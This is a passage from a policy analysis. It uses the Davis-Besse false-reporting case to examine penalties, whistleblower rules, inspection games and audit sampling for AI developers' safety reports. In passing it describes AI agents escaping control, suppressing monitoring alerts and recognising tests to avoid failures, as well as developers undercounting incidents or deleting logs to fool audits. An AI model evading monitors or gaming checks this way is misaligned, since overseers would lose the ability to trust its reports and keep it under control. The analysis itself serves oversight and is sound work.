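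Some of the other evidence was hard to miss. Staff seldom had to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they removed boric acid from them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected particles of rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the NRC's resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rusty deposits. The inspector did not remember it, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant at the time.

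The resident inspectors would have noticed a scram, but they didn't know what the rust meant. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer and was short of staff in the region. Its inspectors had rarely checked corrosion programmes because they had higher priorities, and in 2000 the NRC had dropped that inspection.

### The price of each violation

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a prohibited leak | $5,000,000 |
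| Wilfully false records of the cleaning and inspection | $110,000 |
| Wilfully closing problem reports without finding the cause | $110,000 |
| Wilfully failing to follow the corrosion procedure | $110,000 |
| Wilfully false answers to Bulletin 2001-01 | $120,000 |

The two information violations cost FirstEnergy $230,000, about 4% of the total. The NRC's usual formula would have doubled both fines, because the company had not found the violations itself and had needed a lot of pushing to correct them. But the NRC's policy capped fines at $110,000 or $120,000 per violation per day, depending on the date, and the agency in effect counted each violation as lasting one day. The first false answers went uncorrected for 166 days before the plant shut down. A fine of $120,000 for each of those days would have come to about $20 million.

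The NRC calculated the maximum fine for the leak by the day, which came to about $75 million for the 21 months of operation. It chose a fine of $5 million, saying that it aimed to deter, not punish, and that the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal.

The Justice Department secured a larger payment through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges as long as the company meets certain conditions. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). More than $23 million of this was fines, and the rest went to community projects such as restoring wetlands. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

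The department said the penalty reflected the revenue that FirstEnergy gained by delaying the inspection. GAO's figures make this plausible. In a routine shutdown, the company spent about $550,000 a day on replacement electricity, so the 47-day delay from 31 December to 16 February would have been worth about $26 million. However, a penalty that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent unless the company is almost certain to be caught.

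The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, nearly 20 times the two penalties combined. The money went mostly on repairs and replacement power. Not all of this loss resulted from lying, because an honest answer in September 2001 would also have led to a shutdown and probably to expensive repairs. The shutdown punished the company for neglecting the reactor head, regardless of whether it had told the truth about it.

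### What individuals knew

FirstEnergy's answers contradicted its own files, so they were easy to prove false. It was much harder to prove that a particular person had known they were false. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) is the source for most of the outcomes below.

| Person | Criminal case | Five-year ban from NRC-licensed work |
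|---|---|---|
| David Geisen, engineering manager | Convicted on three of five counts in 2007 | Imposed in 2006, set aside in 2009 |
| Andrew Siemaszko, engineer for the cooling system | Convicted on three counts at a separate trial | Imposed in 2005; he accepted it in 2009 |
| Rodney Cook, contractor | Acquitted on all counts | None |
| Prasoon Goyal, design engineer | Deferred prosecution; testified at Geisen's trial | None |
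| Steven Moffitt, Geisen's superior, and Dale Miller | Testified at Geisen's trial | Imposed in 2005; both settled in 2006 |

Prosecutors indicted nobody senior to Geisen. The prosecution's *Answering Brief for the United States*, by Cruden, Ballantine and colleagues, describes him as one of several managers who coordinated the response to the bulletin. He approved written answers and gave presentations to the NRC. He also wrote captions for photographs of past inspections that, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), failed to show "mountains" of boric acid. The jury convicted him of concealing facts from the NRC and of making false statements in two of the company's letters, but acquitted him over two others. The judge sentenced him to four months of home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours of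 community service and a $7,500 fine. Siemaszko received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine.

At trial, the prosecution argued that Geisen had known the statements were false or had at least deliberately avoided learning the truth. The judge told the jury that it could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The judge also did not let Geisen tell the jury that he had turned down a deferred prosecution agreement of his own. Geisen argued on appeal that the government had not proved he knew the statements were false. In July 2010 the appeals court upheld both the instruction on deliberate ignorance and the convictions, with one of the three judges dissenting in part (Gibbons (2010), in *United States v. Geisen*).

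The NRC's own judges, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, came to a different conclusion about Geisen's ban. NRC staff had to show only that he more likely than not knew the information was false, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. They argued that the question was already settled because the jury must have found that he actually knew. In August 2009 the Board ruled that the staff had not shown that Geisen knew, and the Commission upheld the ruling.

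So a jury convicted Geisen under the stricter standard of proof, while the Board cleared him under the looser one. The two results are compatible if the jury relied on deliberate ignorance, but juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether it did. The Board may also have believed Geisen when the jury did not.

Geisen's ban had taken effect immediately and had run for more than three and a half of its five years when the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board set it aside. Although he won his case, the Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys’ Fees)* (2011) denied him his legal costs. In a memorandum on the case, the Commission ordered a review of how its own cases and criminal prosecutions affect each other, and of how much a person must know to be guilty of deliberate misconduct.

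The case against the company was much simpler. A licensee breaks 10 CFR 50.9 if its information is materially wrong, regardless of who knew, and FirstEnergy paid the fine. Penalties for individuals depend on what they knew, so if only actual knowledge counts, a manager who signs a report is safer not looking at the evidence behind it. Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge removes some of that protection, but it could also punish a manager who was careless or overworked. A more practical remedy is to record what each person reviewed before signing. System cards would have the same problem, because the people who approve them may never have read the transcripts or logs behind the figures.

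### What changed afterwards

FirstEnergy replaced the reactor head and the plant's management before the NRC let the plant restart in March 2004. The NRC ordered outside assessments of the plant every year for five years, and reviewed 20 of them before declaring itself satisfied in 2009.

The NRC also changed its own practices. It required plants at risk of this kind of corrosion to inspect the head's surface and look for cracks before a leak could start. It trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid, paid more attention to problems that licensees had left unresolved for years, and began auditing whether licensees kept their commitments. The minimum of 90% staffing for resident inspectors also dates from these reforms.

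In 2010 a required inspection found flaws in 24 nozzles of the replacement head. The acid had not yet damaged the head's structure. The NRC thinks the plant could have ended up in a situation similar to the one in 2002 without the inspection.

FirstEnergy's reporting did not improve as clearly. In December 2006, eleven months after the deferred prosecution agreement, the company submitted an expert report on the damage as part of a dispute with its insurer. The company had told the NRC that the leak behind the damage had lasted more than four years. The report concluded that the cavity could have developed in as little as four months after substantial leakage began. This was important safety information because a plant that inspects the head only every two years could miss corrosion that fast.

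The NRC learned of the report two months later. It asked FirstEnergy to explain the differences, and in May 2007 the company replied that the new timeline was more accurate but that it had not evaluated all of the report's assumptions. In June it said its original analysis was still the best basis for preventing a repeat. It also admitted that it should have communicated more promptly.

In August the NRC's *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2007) made several of the company's promises legally binding. FirstEnergy had to train staff to recognise information the NRC would want, and to screen technical reports written for commercial disputes. In January 2008 an outside consultant had to check whether the training had worked, with a second review a year later. The order imposed no fine, and the NRC did not accuse the company of lying. Still, the episode suggests that even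 after two large penalties, some people at the company had not learned to tell the NRC promptly about important findings.

Falsification did not disappear from the industry either, as a later enforcement case at Arkansas Nuclear One (EA-12-275) concerned falsified records of emergency drills. But one case does not show how common the practice is.

### Whether the penalties changed behaviour

The penalties did not help expose the false reports. The criminal investigation began because engineers found the hole, and the inspectors sent to find its cause noticed irregularities in the company's answers to the bulletin. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says the hole was found "by chance" during a repair. If the nozzle had not tipped, the NRC might never have compared the answers with the videotapes.

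Punishment was also slow. The NRC's fine came three years after the discovery, the indictments nearly four, and the first convictions more than five. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because investigators had to establish who knew what. But a manager deciding whether to mention an awkward fact may not worry much about a trial five years away.

The best argument for the penalties is that they may have deterred other companies. A reactor operator that read about the trials had good reason to check its own files before writing to the NRC, and the yearly checks of indicator data found very few violations. This effect can't be measured, though, because the same companies also faced new inspections and had all seen the consequences of FirstEnergy's neglect. The evidence from Davis-Besse favours the inspections. A required inspection caught the cracks in 2010, while the company was slow to share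 an important report less than a year after agreeing to pay $28 million.

The NRC objected to GAO's criticism, saying that it has to rely heavily on licensees for complete and accurate information. Any regulator with thousands of records to watch has to do the same, which is why a rule like 10 CFR 50.9 is essential. But GAO was right that the NRC should not rely too much on what licensees report. In its letter of October 2001, FirstEnergy mentioned that it had videotapes of its past inspections and had reviewed them again. One tape, from 17 April 2000, clearly showed large deposits of boric acid on the head. An NRC engineer who watched it in autumn 2001 would have had good reason to reject the company's answers.

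## Setting penalties for false reporting by AI developers

FirstEnergy's delay at Davis-Besse was worth about $26 million to the company, but the NRC fined it only $230,000 for the false information. The economist Gary Becker showed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) how to judge whether a penalty is large enough. In its simplest form, his condition is that a false report doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

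where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the false report. If *p* is 10%, a $1 million fine deters only false reports worth less than $100,000. To deter a false report that avoids a $500 million delay, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion.

*p* depends on how likely someone is to discover the falsehood and how likely a regulator is to then prove it. If outsiders discovered one in five false reports and the regulator won half of its cases, *p* would be 10%. Any loss of customers' trust adds to *F*.

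Becker pointed out that a government can raise a fine at almost no cost but has to pay for inspectors to raise the chance of detection. However, a company can't pay more than it has, and a court would hesitate to ruin a developer over one false sentence in a system card. If the fine for every false statement were $5 billion, a developer that had already made a minor false statement would also have little reason to avoid a serious one.

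### The law in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

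The ban exempts honest mistakes if the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable given the situation at the time. A manager who sincerely believed a low incident count but had refused to look at the logs would probably fail the reasonableness condition. The state would therefore rely less on proving what individuals knew than prosecutors did in the Davis-Besse trials. Weak elicitation would be harder to punish, because a developer could argue that its tests were as thorough as its rivals'.

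The ban is also narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a false figure for how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would normally fall outside the ban. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while amending the bill.

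New York's RAISE Act will also prohibit false or misleading statements when it takes effect in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

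Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this power took effect on 2 August 2026. The offences include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

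The table applies Becker's condition to each law. The EU row assumes an annual turnover of $20 billion, about the annualized revenue Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
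| EU, AI Act | $600 million | $60 million |

A developer that repeats a false figure in several documents may commit several violations. But even 50 fines at California's maximum would total $50 million, which would deter only gains of up to $5 million. Better detection can't make up for such a low cap, because a $1 million fine doesn't deter a $500 million gain even if the company is certain to pay it. In the EU example, the fine would be enough to deter false reporting if *p* were above 83%.

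The EU offence covers answers to the Commission, so a misleading sentence in a system card would be punishable only if it broke another duty under the act. The AI Office could partly close this gap by asking a developer to confirm its published figures and state how many times it ran each test, because a false answer would be punishable.

### Lawsuits over statements about safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders did make some of the early accusations, including two against OpenAI that don't depend on a false safety figure. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the advocacy group whose work Gallagher describes, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing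 GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). In September the group said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen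 it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November under older laws. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies.

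The allegation closest to a false safety indicator concerns the number of incidents. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers are based on the same definition, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. A company can publish some incidents without claiming the list is complete, so the gap doesn't prove false reporting. But outsiders could not have worked out the larger number by testing OpenAI's products. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents.

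*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only about $265,000. But courts can count violations much more broadly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which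 would reduce *G* in Becker's condition.

The other state lawsuits are mainly about what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT. Florida sued in June for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states had sued by November, Boone reports, alleging that the chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. These cases could establish when a general assurance of safety is deceptive, but they will probably offer less guidance on the test scores and incident counts in system cards.

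### Liability to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public is also subject to securities law. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue if the registration statement for the shares contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading.

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026, which said the company had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, was a registration statement of this kind. Liability gives a company a reason to prefer that claim to the more reassuring one Anthropic had published in August, because investors rarely sue over an overstated risk. But METR's findings were already public, so we can't tell how much the fear of lawsuits mattered. Although the claim rested partly on "what we expect from future models", the law that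 protects many listed companies' forecasts from private lawsuits doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

Once a developer's shares are trading, Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements anywhere, including in a system card. To win a case, investors have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion exaggerates how well its safeguards work, and its shares fall by 5% when this comes out. If a tenth of the shares changed hands at the inflated price, the buyers lost about $2.5 billion. Settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses, but the potential liability is still far above SB 53's cap.

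Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. A false score on a biological-weapons test might never affect the share price, and then investors would have no loss to recover. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that private investors can sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over half-truths but not over pure silence. A developer that publishes no incident count may therefore be safer from such lawsuits than one that publishes an incomplete count.

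### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Staff are the most likely to know that an internal figure is false, so protecting them is one of the easiest ways to raise *p*, the chance of catching a false report. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

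These protections apply only to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false figure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees may report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but the section would not by itself protect an employee who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

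The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. Yicai, a Chinese business news site, also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

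None of these AI laws pays whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The penalty for a single SB 53 violation cannot exceed that threshold. A 10% reward from a $100 million penalty would be $10 million, which might compensate a senior AI researcher for losing a job and unvested shares.

Some evidence suggests that rewards lead more employees to expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named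 employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Rewards can attract weak claims and encourage staff to wait while a violation grows. A regulator could discourage waiting by paying less for late reports.

Regular audits would also make false reports more likely to be detected. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large AI companies to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

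### How heavy penalties could make reports worse

A developer can avoid making a false statement by saying less. If a wrong number could cost the company $5 billion, its lawyers will want to replace "2% of attacks succeeded" with "our safeguards are robust", which is much harder to disprove. Staff may also stop running tests whose results the company would have to explain.

Gallagher describes how Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed commitments remain in the company's voluntary policy. The penalty for breaking a framework therefore applies to the vaguer document. However, the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is broad enough to cover claims about the voluntary policy too.

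According to Boone, the Attorney General in California's lawsuit cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is entitled to use this evidence, and it would be strange to ignore public admissions. But the lawsuit gives developers another reason for caution, because a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing similar findings would be risky.

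Regulators can make reports less vague by specifying what they must contain, such as the number of attempts and the range of results. They can also punish false reports without punishing honest reports of bad results. This is hard in practice, because an honest report of an escaped AI agent may reveal that the company broke another law.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator can keep penalties high without encouraging silence by offering a lower penalty to those who report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this doesn't weaken deterrence if the lower penalty is about equal to what a violator would expect to pay on average by staying silent.

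Suppose a developer discovers that it omitted 28 incidents from a count. The penalty is $5 billion and the chance of having to pay it is 10%, so staying silent costs $500 million on average. If confessing costs the full $5 billion, the developer will keep quiet. If confessing costs $499 million, it does slightly better by coming forward. Deterrence is almost unchanged, because a company that plans to lie and confess later still expects to pay $499 million. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation. But if confessing carried no penalty, a company could lie, benefit for a year and then confess.

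The EPA has used a similar approach since 1995. It can cancel the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it, normally within 21 days, and corrects it. The company must come forward before the agency or someone else would have found the violation. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

The evidence on leniency for self-reporting is encouraging but mixed. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Leniency therefore seems to complement inspections, as the theory predicts, since a company that doesn't expect anyone to find its violation has little reason to report it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) found that companies that reported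 themselves and committed to policing their own conduct later improved their compliance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that self-reported violations were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. AI developers might likewise report small errors, such as a mislabelled chart, but not serious ones, such as leaving an incident out of their figures.

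For AI, the discount would have to cover more than one authority. A developer that confessed to California could still face action from shareholders, other states and the EU, so confessing might raise its expected costs even if California waived the entire fine. SB 53 exempts critical incident reports from the state's public records law, which helps to keep a confession private but doesn't stop a court from ordering its disclosure. Legislators could also bar other parties from using a prompt confession as evidence in civil cases. This would make confession more attractive, but people harmed by the incident could lose the best evidence for their claims.

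## Deciding how much to check and combining the methods

Lower penalties for developers that self-report are effective only alongside checks, but no regulator can check every figure from every developer. Regulators therefore have to decide which methods to use, how often to use them and how large a sample to take.

### What each method would catch

The table compares the four methods against the five kinds of gaming and against one form of false reporting, leaving events out of a count. The entries are judgments, because nobody has yet tried all four methods on the same developer.

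| Gaming | Record checks | Auditor access | Undisclosed or rotating tests | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Partly: records show the attempts and tools used | Yes, if the auditor can run stronger tests | Only if the tester elicits better than the developer | Weak deterrent, because effort is hard to judge |
| Redefinition | Yes, if the inspector recounts under the old definition | Yes: staff can explain the change | No | Deter it only if the rules fix the definition |
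| Most favourable run | Yes, if the developer logs every run | Yes | Often: repeat tests give worse results | Deter it if the developer must state the number of runs |
| Training towards the test | Rarely | Partly, if the auditor can search the training data | Yes | Little effect, because it often breaks no rule |
| Neglect of the unmeasured | No | Partly: staff may know of it | Yes, if the draw includes the neglected area | Little effect |
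| Events left out of a count | Yes, if another record of the event exists | Usually, though forged logs could fool the auditor | No | Deter it if discovery is likely |

Record checks and undisclosed tests complement each other well because inspectors can use records to check past events, which nobody can rerun, and the tests to expose training that leaves no trace in an incident log. Auditor access helps in every row, but it takes the most time.

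Using two methods exposes more false counts than using one only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose a record check and an audit each have a 50% chance of exposing a false count. If those chances are independent, the two together expose 75% of false counts, but if both rely on the same falsified logs, the second exposes almost none that the first missed.

### Why inspections should be random

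An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir describe it in their survey *Inspection games* as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. The field grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections allowed by a treaty, for example to check whether earth tremors were secret nuclear tests.

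If ticket inspectors on public transport came only on Mondays, for example, passengers could travel free the rest of the week. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is one passenger in 20, and dodging the fare then costs as much on average as paying it. The checks also have to be a surprise. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

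*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports a figure 12 times and an auditor who checks four of the reports. When the company knew which four would be checked, it exaggerated only in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the company didn't know, it either exaggerated every time or guessed which reports would be checked. The auditor caught it in all 30 runs with each strategy, usually within the first few reports. The researchers tried only these two simple strategies, so a cleverer company might have avoided detection for longer.

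Random timing is not enough if the company can count the visits. A developer that knows it will get one inspection a year can misreport freely once the inspector has left. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates the inspector's best strategy. If the penalty equals the gain from one violation, an inspector with one visit in 12 months should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13. The higher probability in the last month discourages the company from waiting to see whether the visit has already happened. A simpler method is to give each month an independent one-in-12 chance of a visit, so that a visit in January doesn't make one in February less likely. However, about 35% of developers would then get no visit in a given year.

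The regulator can still publish how often it checks and what result will trigger an alarm. It only has to keep secret what it selects for checking. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best by announcing its rule in advance, provided the other party believes the announcement.

### Why a clean record doesn't justify stopping

von Stengel also considers an inspector who publicly commits to the right random schedule. The other party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and breaks them at every opportunity afterwards. The inspector would find no violations at all until the inspections ended. But a company that never intended to cheat would produce exactly the same record, so the record can't tell the inspector which kind of company it is dealing with.

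For the same reason, the "very few" violations that the NRC's staff cited could not show whether the yearly indicator checks were still needed. However, the company in von Stengel's model cares only about gains and penalties. Because real companies employ people with consciences, ending inspections may do much less harm than the model predicts.

A regulator that gains the power to impose larger fines should keep its inspection rate fixed if it wants fewer violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in classical inspection games. When the fine rises, the inspector can inspect less often, and the violation rate ends up where it was. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, although offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

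### How large a sample to take

Suppose a developer reports 4 serious safeguard failures per million sessions, where a session is one conversation or task, but the true rate is 20 per million. The regulator can check a random sample of sessions from the developer's logs for failures itself.

If failures occur independently and are rare, the number in the sample follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding exactly *k* failures is

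P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

where λ is the expected number, or the failure rate times the sample size.

| Sample and result | If the report is right (4 per million) | At the true rate (20 per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 sessions: expected failures | 0.6 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one | 1 − e^(−0.6) = 45% | 1 − e^(−3) = 95% |
| 500,000 sessions: expected failures | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of six or more | 2% | 93% |

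Finding a failure in the smaller sample would be only weak evidence that the report is wrong. The sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure at the true rate, but a 45% chance even if the report is right. Finding exactly one would support the developer's report, since that is about twice as likely at the reported rate (33%) as at the true rate (15%). Finding none would be fairly reassuring.

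With 500,000 sessions, the regulator can set an alarm at six failures. The chance of an alarm is one minus the chance of five or fewer:

P(6 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

At the true rate, λ is 10 and the sum in brackets is about 1,478. Multiplying by e^(−10) gives a 0.067 chance of five or fewer, so the regulator detects the false report about 93% of the time. At the reported rate, λ is 2, the sum is 7.27, and the chance of five or fewer is 0.983, so the false-alarm rate is about 2%. A result of exactly five is about equally likely under both rates, so the regulator should then draw more sessions.

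Smaller understatements are much harder to catch. If the true rate were 8 per million, twice the reported figure, the same test would raise an alarm only 21% of the time. To detect that difference about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the regulator would need to check 4 million sessions and set the alarm at 25 failures.

Reading 500,000 sessions at one minute each would take a person more than four years of full-time work, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones for people to judge. If the software missed 30% of failures, the expected number of failures found at the true rate would fall from 10 to 7, and the chance of an alarm from 93% to 70%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a hidden random review of unflagged outputs as one safeguard, but with so few failures per million sessions, reviewers would hardly ever find one that way. The regulator could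 learn more by planting known failures in the sample and counting how many the software finds.

An overall sample also provides little information about small groups of users. If 1% of sessions are in a particular language, a random sample of 500,000 will include only about 5,000 of them. Applying the same test to that language would require either a random sample of 50 million sessions or a separate sample of 500,000 in that language.

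### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the logs are complete. Dresher warned in 1962 that the inspected party might tamper with the population the inspector samples from. If the developer deleted 16 of every 20 failures from its logs, the sample would match the reported rate, and the developer would pass 98% of the time. A larger sample wouldn't help. Auditor access offers the best protection, because an auditor can compare the logs with computing records and customers' complaints. Tamper-evident logs make later deletions visible, and penalties and whistleblower protections make it riskier to ask an employee to delete anything. A determined forger could still evade these checks, since Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out serious deception aren't yet feasible.

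The regulator must also choose the sessions itself, at random and without warning, for the same reason that tests are kept undisclosed. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that the checker choose its sample from real use before the period starts, publish a sealed commitment to that choice, and reveal it afterwards. Neither the developer nor the model can identify the chosen sessions beforehand, and the checker can't swap them later. deVadoss calculated the benefit for a hypothetical system that failed in 6% of tasks when the limit was 5%. If the system recognised every test and avoided 60% of its usual failures there, it wrongly passed 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% with a sealed sample from real use. No one has yet tried the method on a real AI system, and it works only if the model can't detect the checking.

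Finally, the developer and the regulator have to agree on what counts as a failure. A developer that counts only failures that caused damage might honestly report 4 per million when the regulator would count 20. Record checks protect against this if the regulator has published a definition with examples and applies it to the underlying sessions. Before the first real check, both sides could grade the same few hundred sessions to see where they disagree. Someone independent of the developer should make the final decision, because deVadoss points out that a company that controls the grading can corrupt the audit at its source.

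The Poisson formula also assumes that failures are independent. This assumption can fail, for example, when someone posts a successful jailbreak online and hundreds of people copy it within a day. The regulator should therefore check whether the failures in its sample share a cause before concluding that the developer undercounted.

### The order in which to add checks

A regulator with a small staff could add checks in this order:

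1. **Rules for records.** It publishes definitions, requires developers to log every incident and test run, and has them send a hash of the logs every day. It also sets a minimum number of attempts for any published rate. The law needs to punish false answers from the start.
2. **Random record checks.** It compares incident counts with the logs, at times that developers can't predict.
3. **Undisclosed tests.** It runs hidden and rotating tests on released models, or pays a specialist group to do so.
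4. **Deep audits.** It assigns auditors to a few developers each year and gives them access to staff, logs and unreleased models.

The rules for records come first because they take little staff time and nobody can recreate a log that was never kept. The minimum number of attempts matters because a small sample can hide a false figure. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company that based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 widened the margin of error enough to conceal an exaggeration of five percentage points. Auditing more often didn't help, but requiring at least 500 cases exposed the exaggeration at the first audit.

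Record checks come before undisclosed tests because outsiders can already test released models, but almost nobody outside the company can check its internal counts. A regulator mainly concerned about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model should move deep audits up to second place, because record checks and undisclosed tests would reveal little about that capability.

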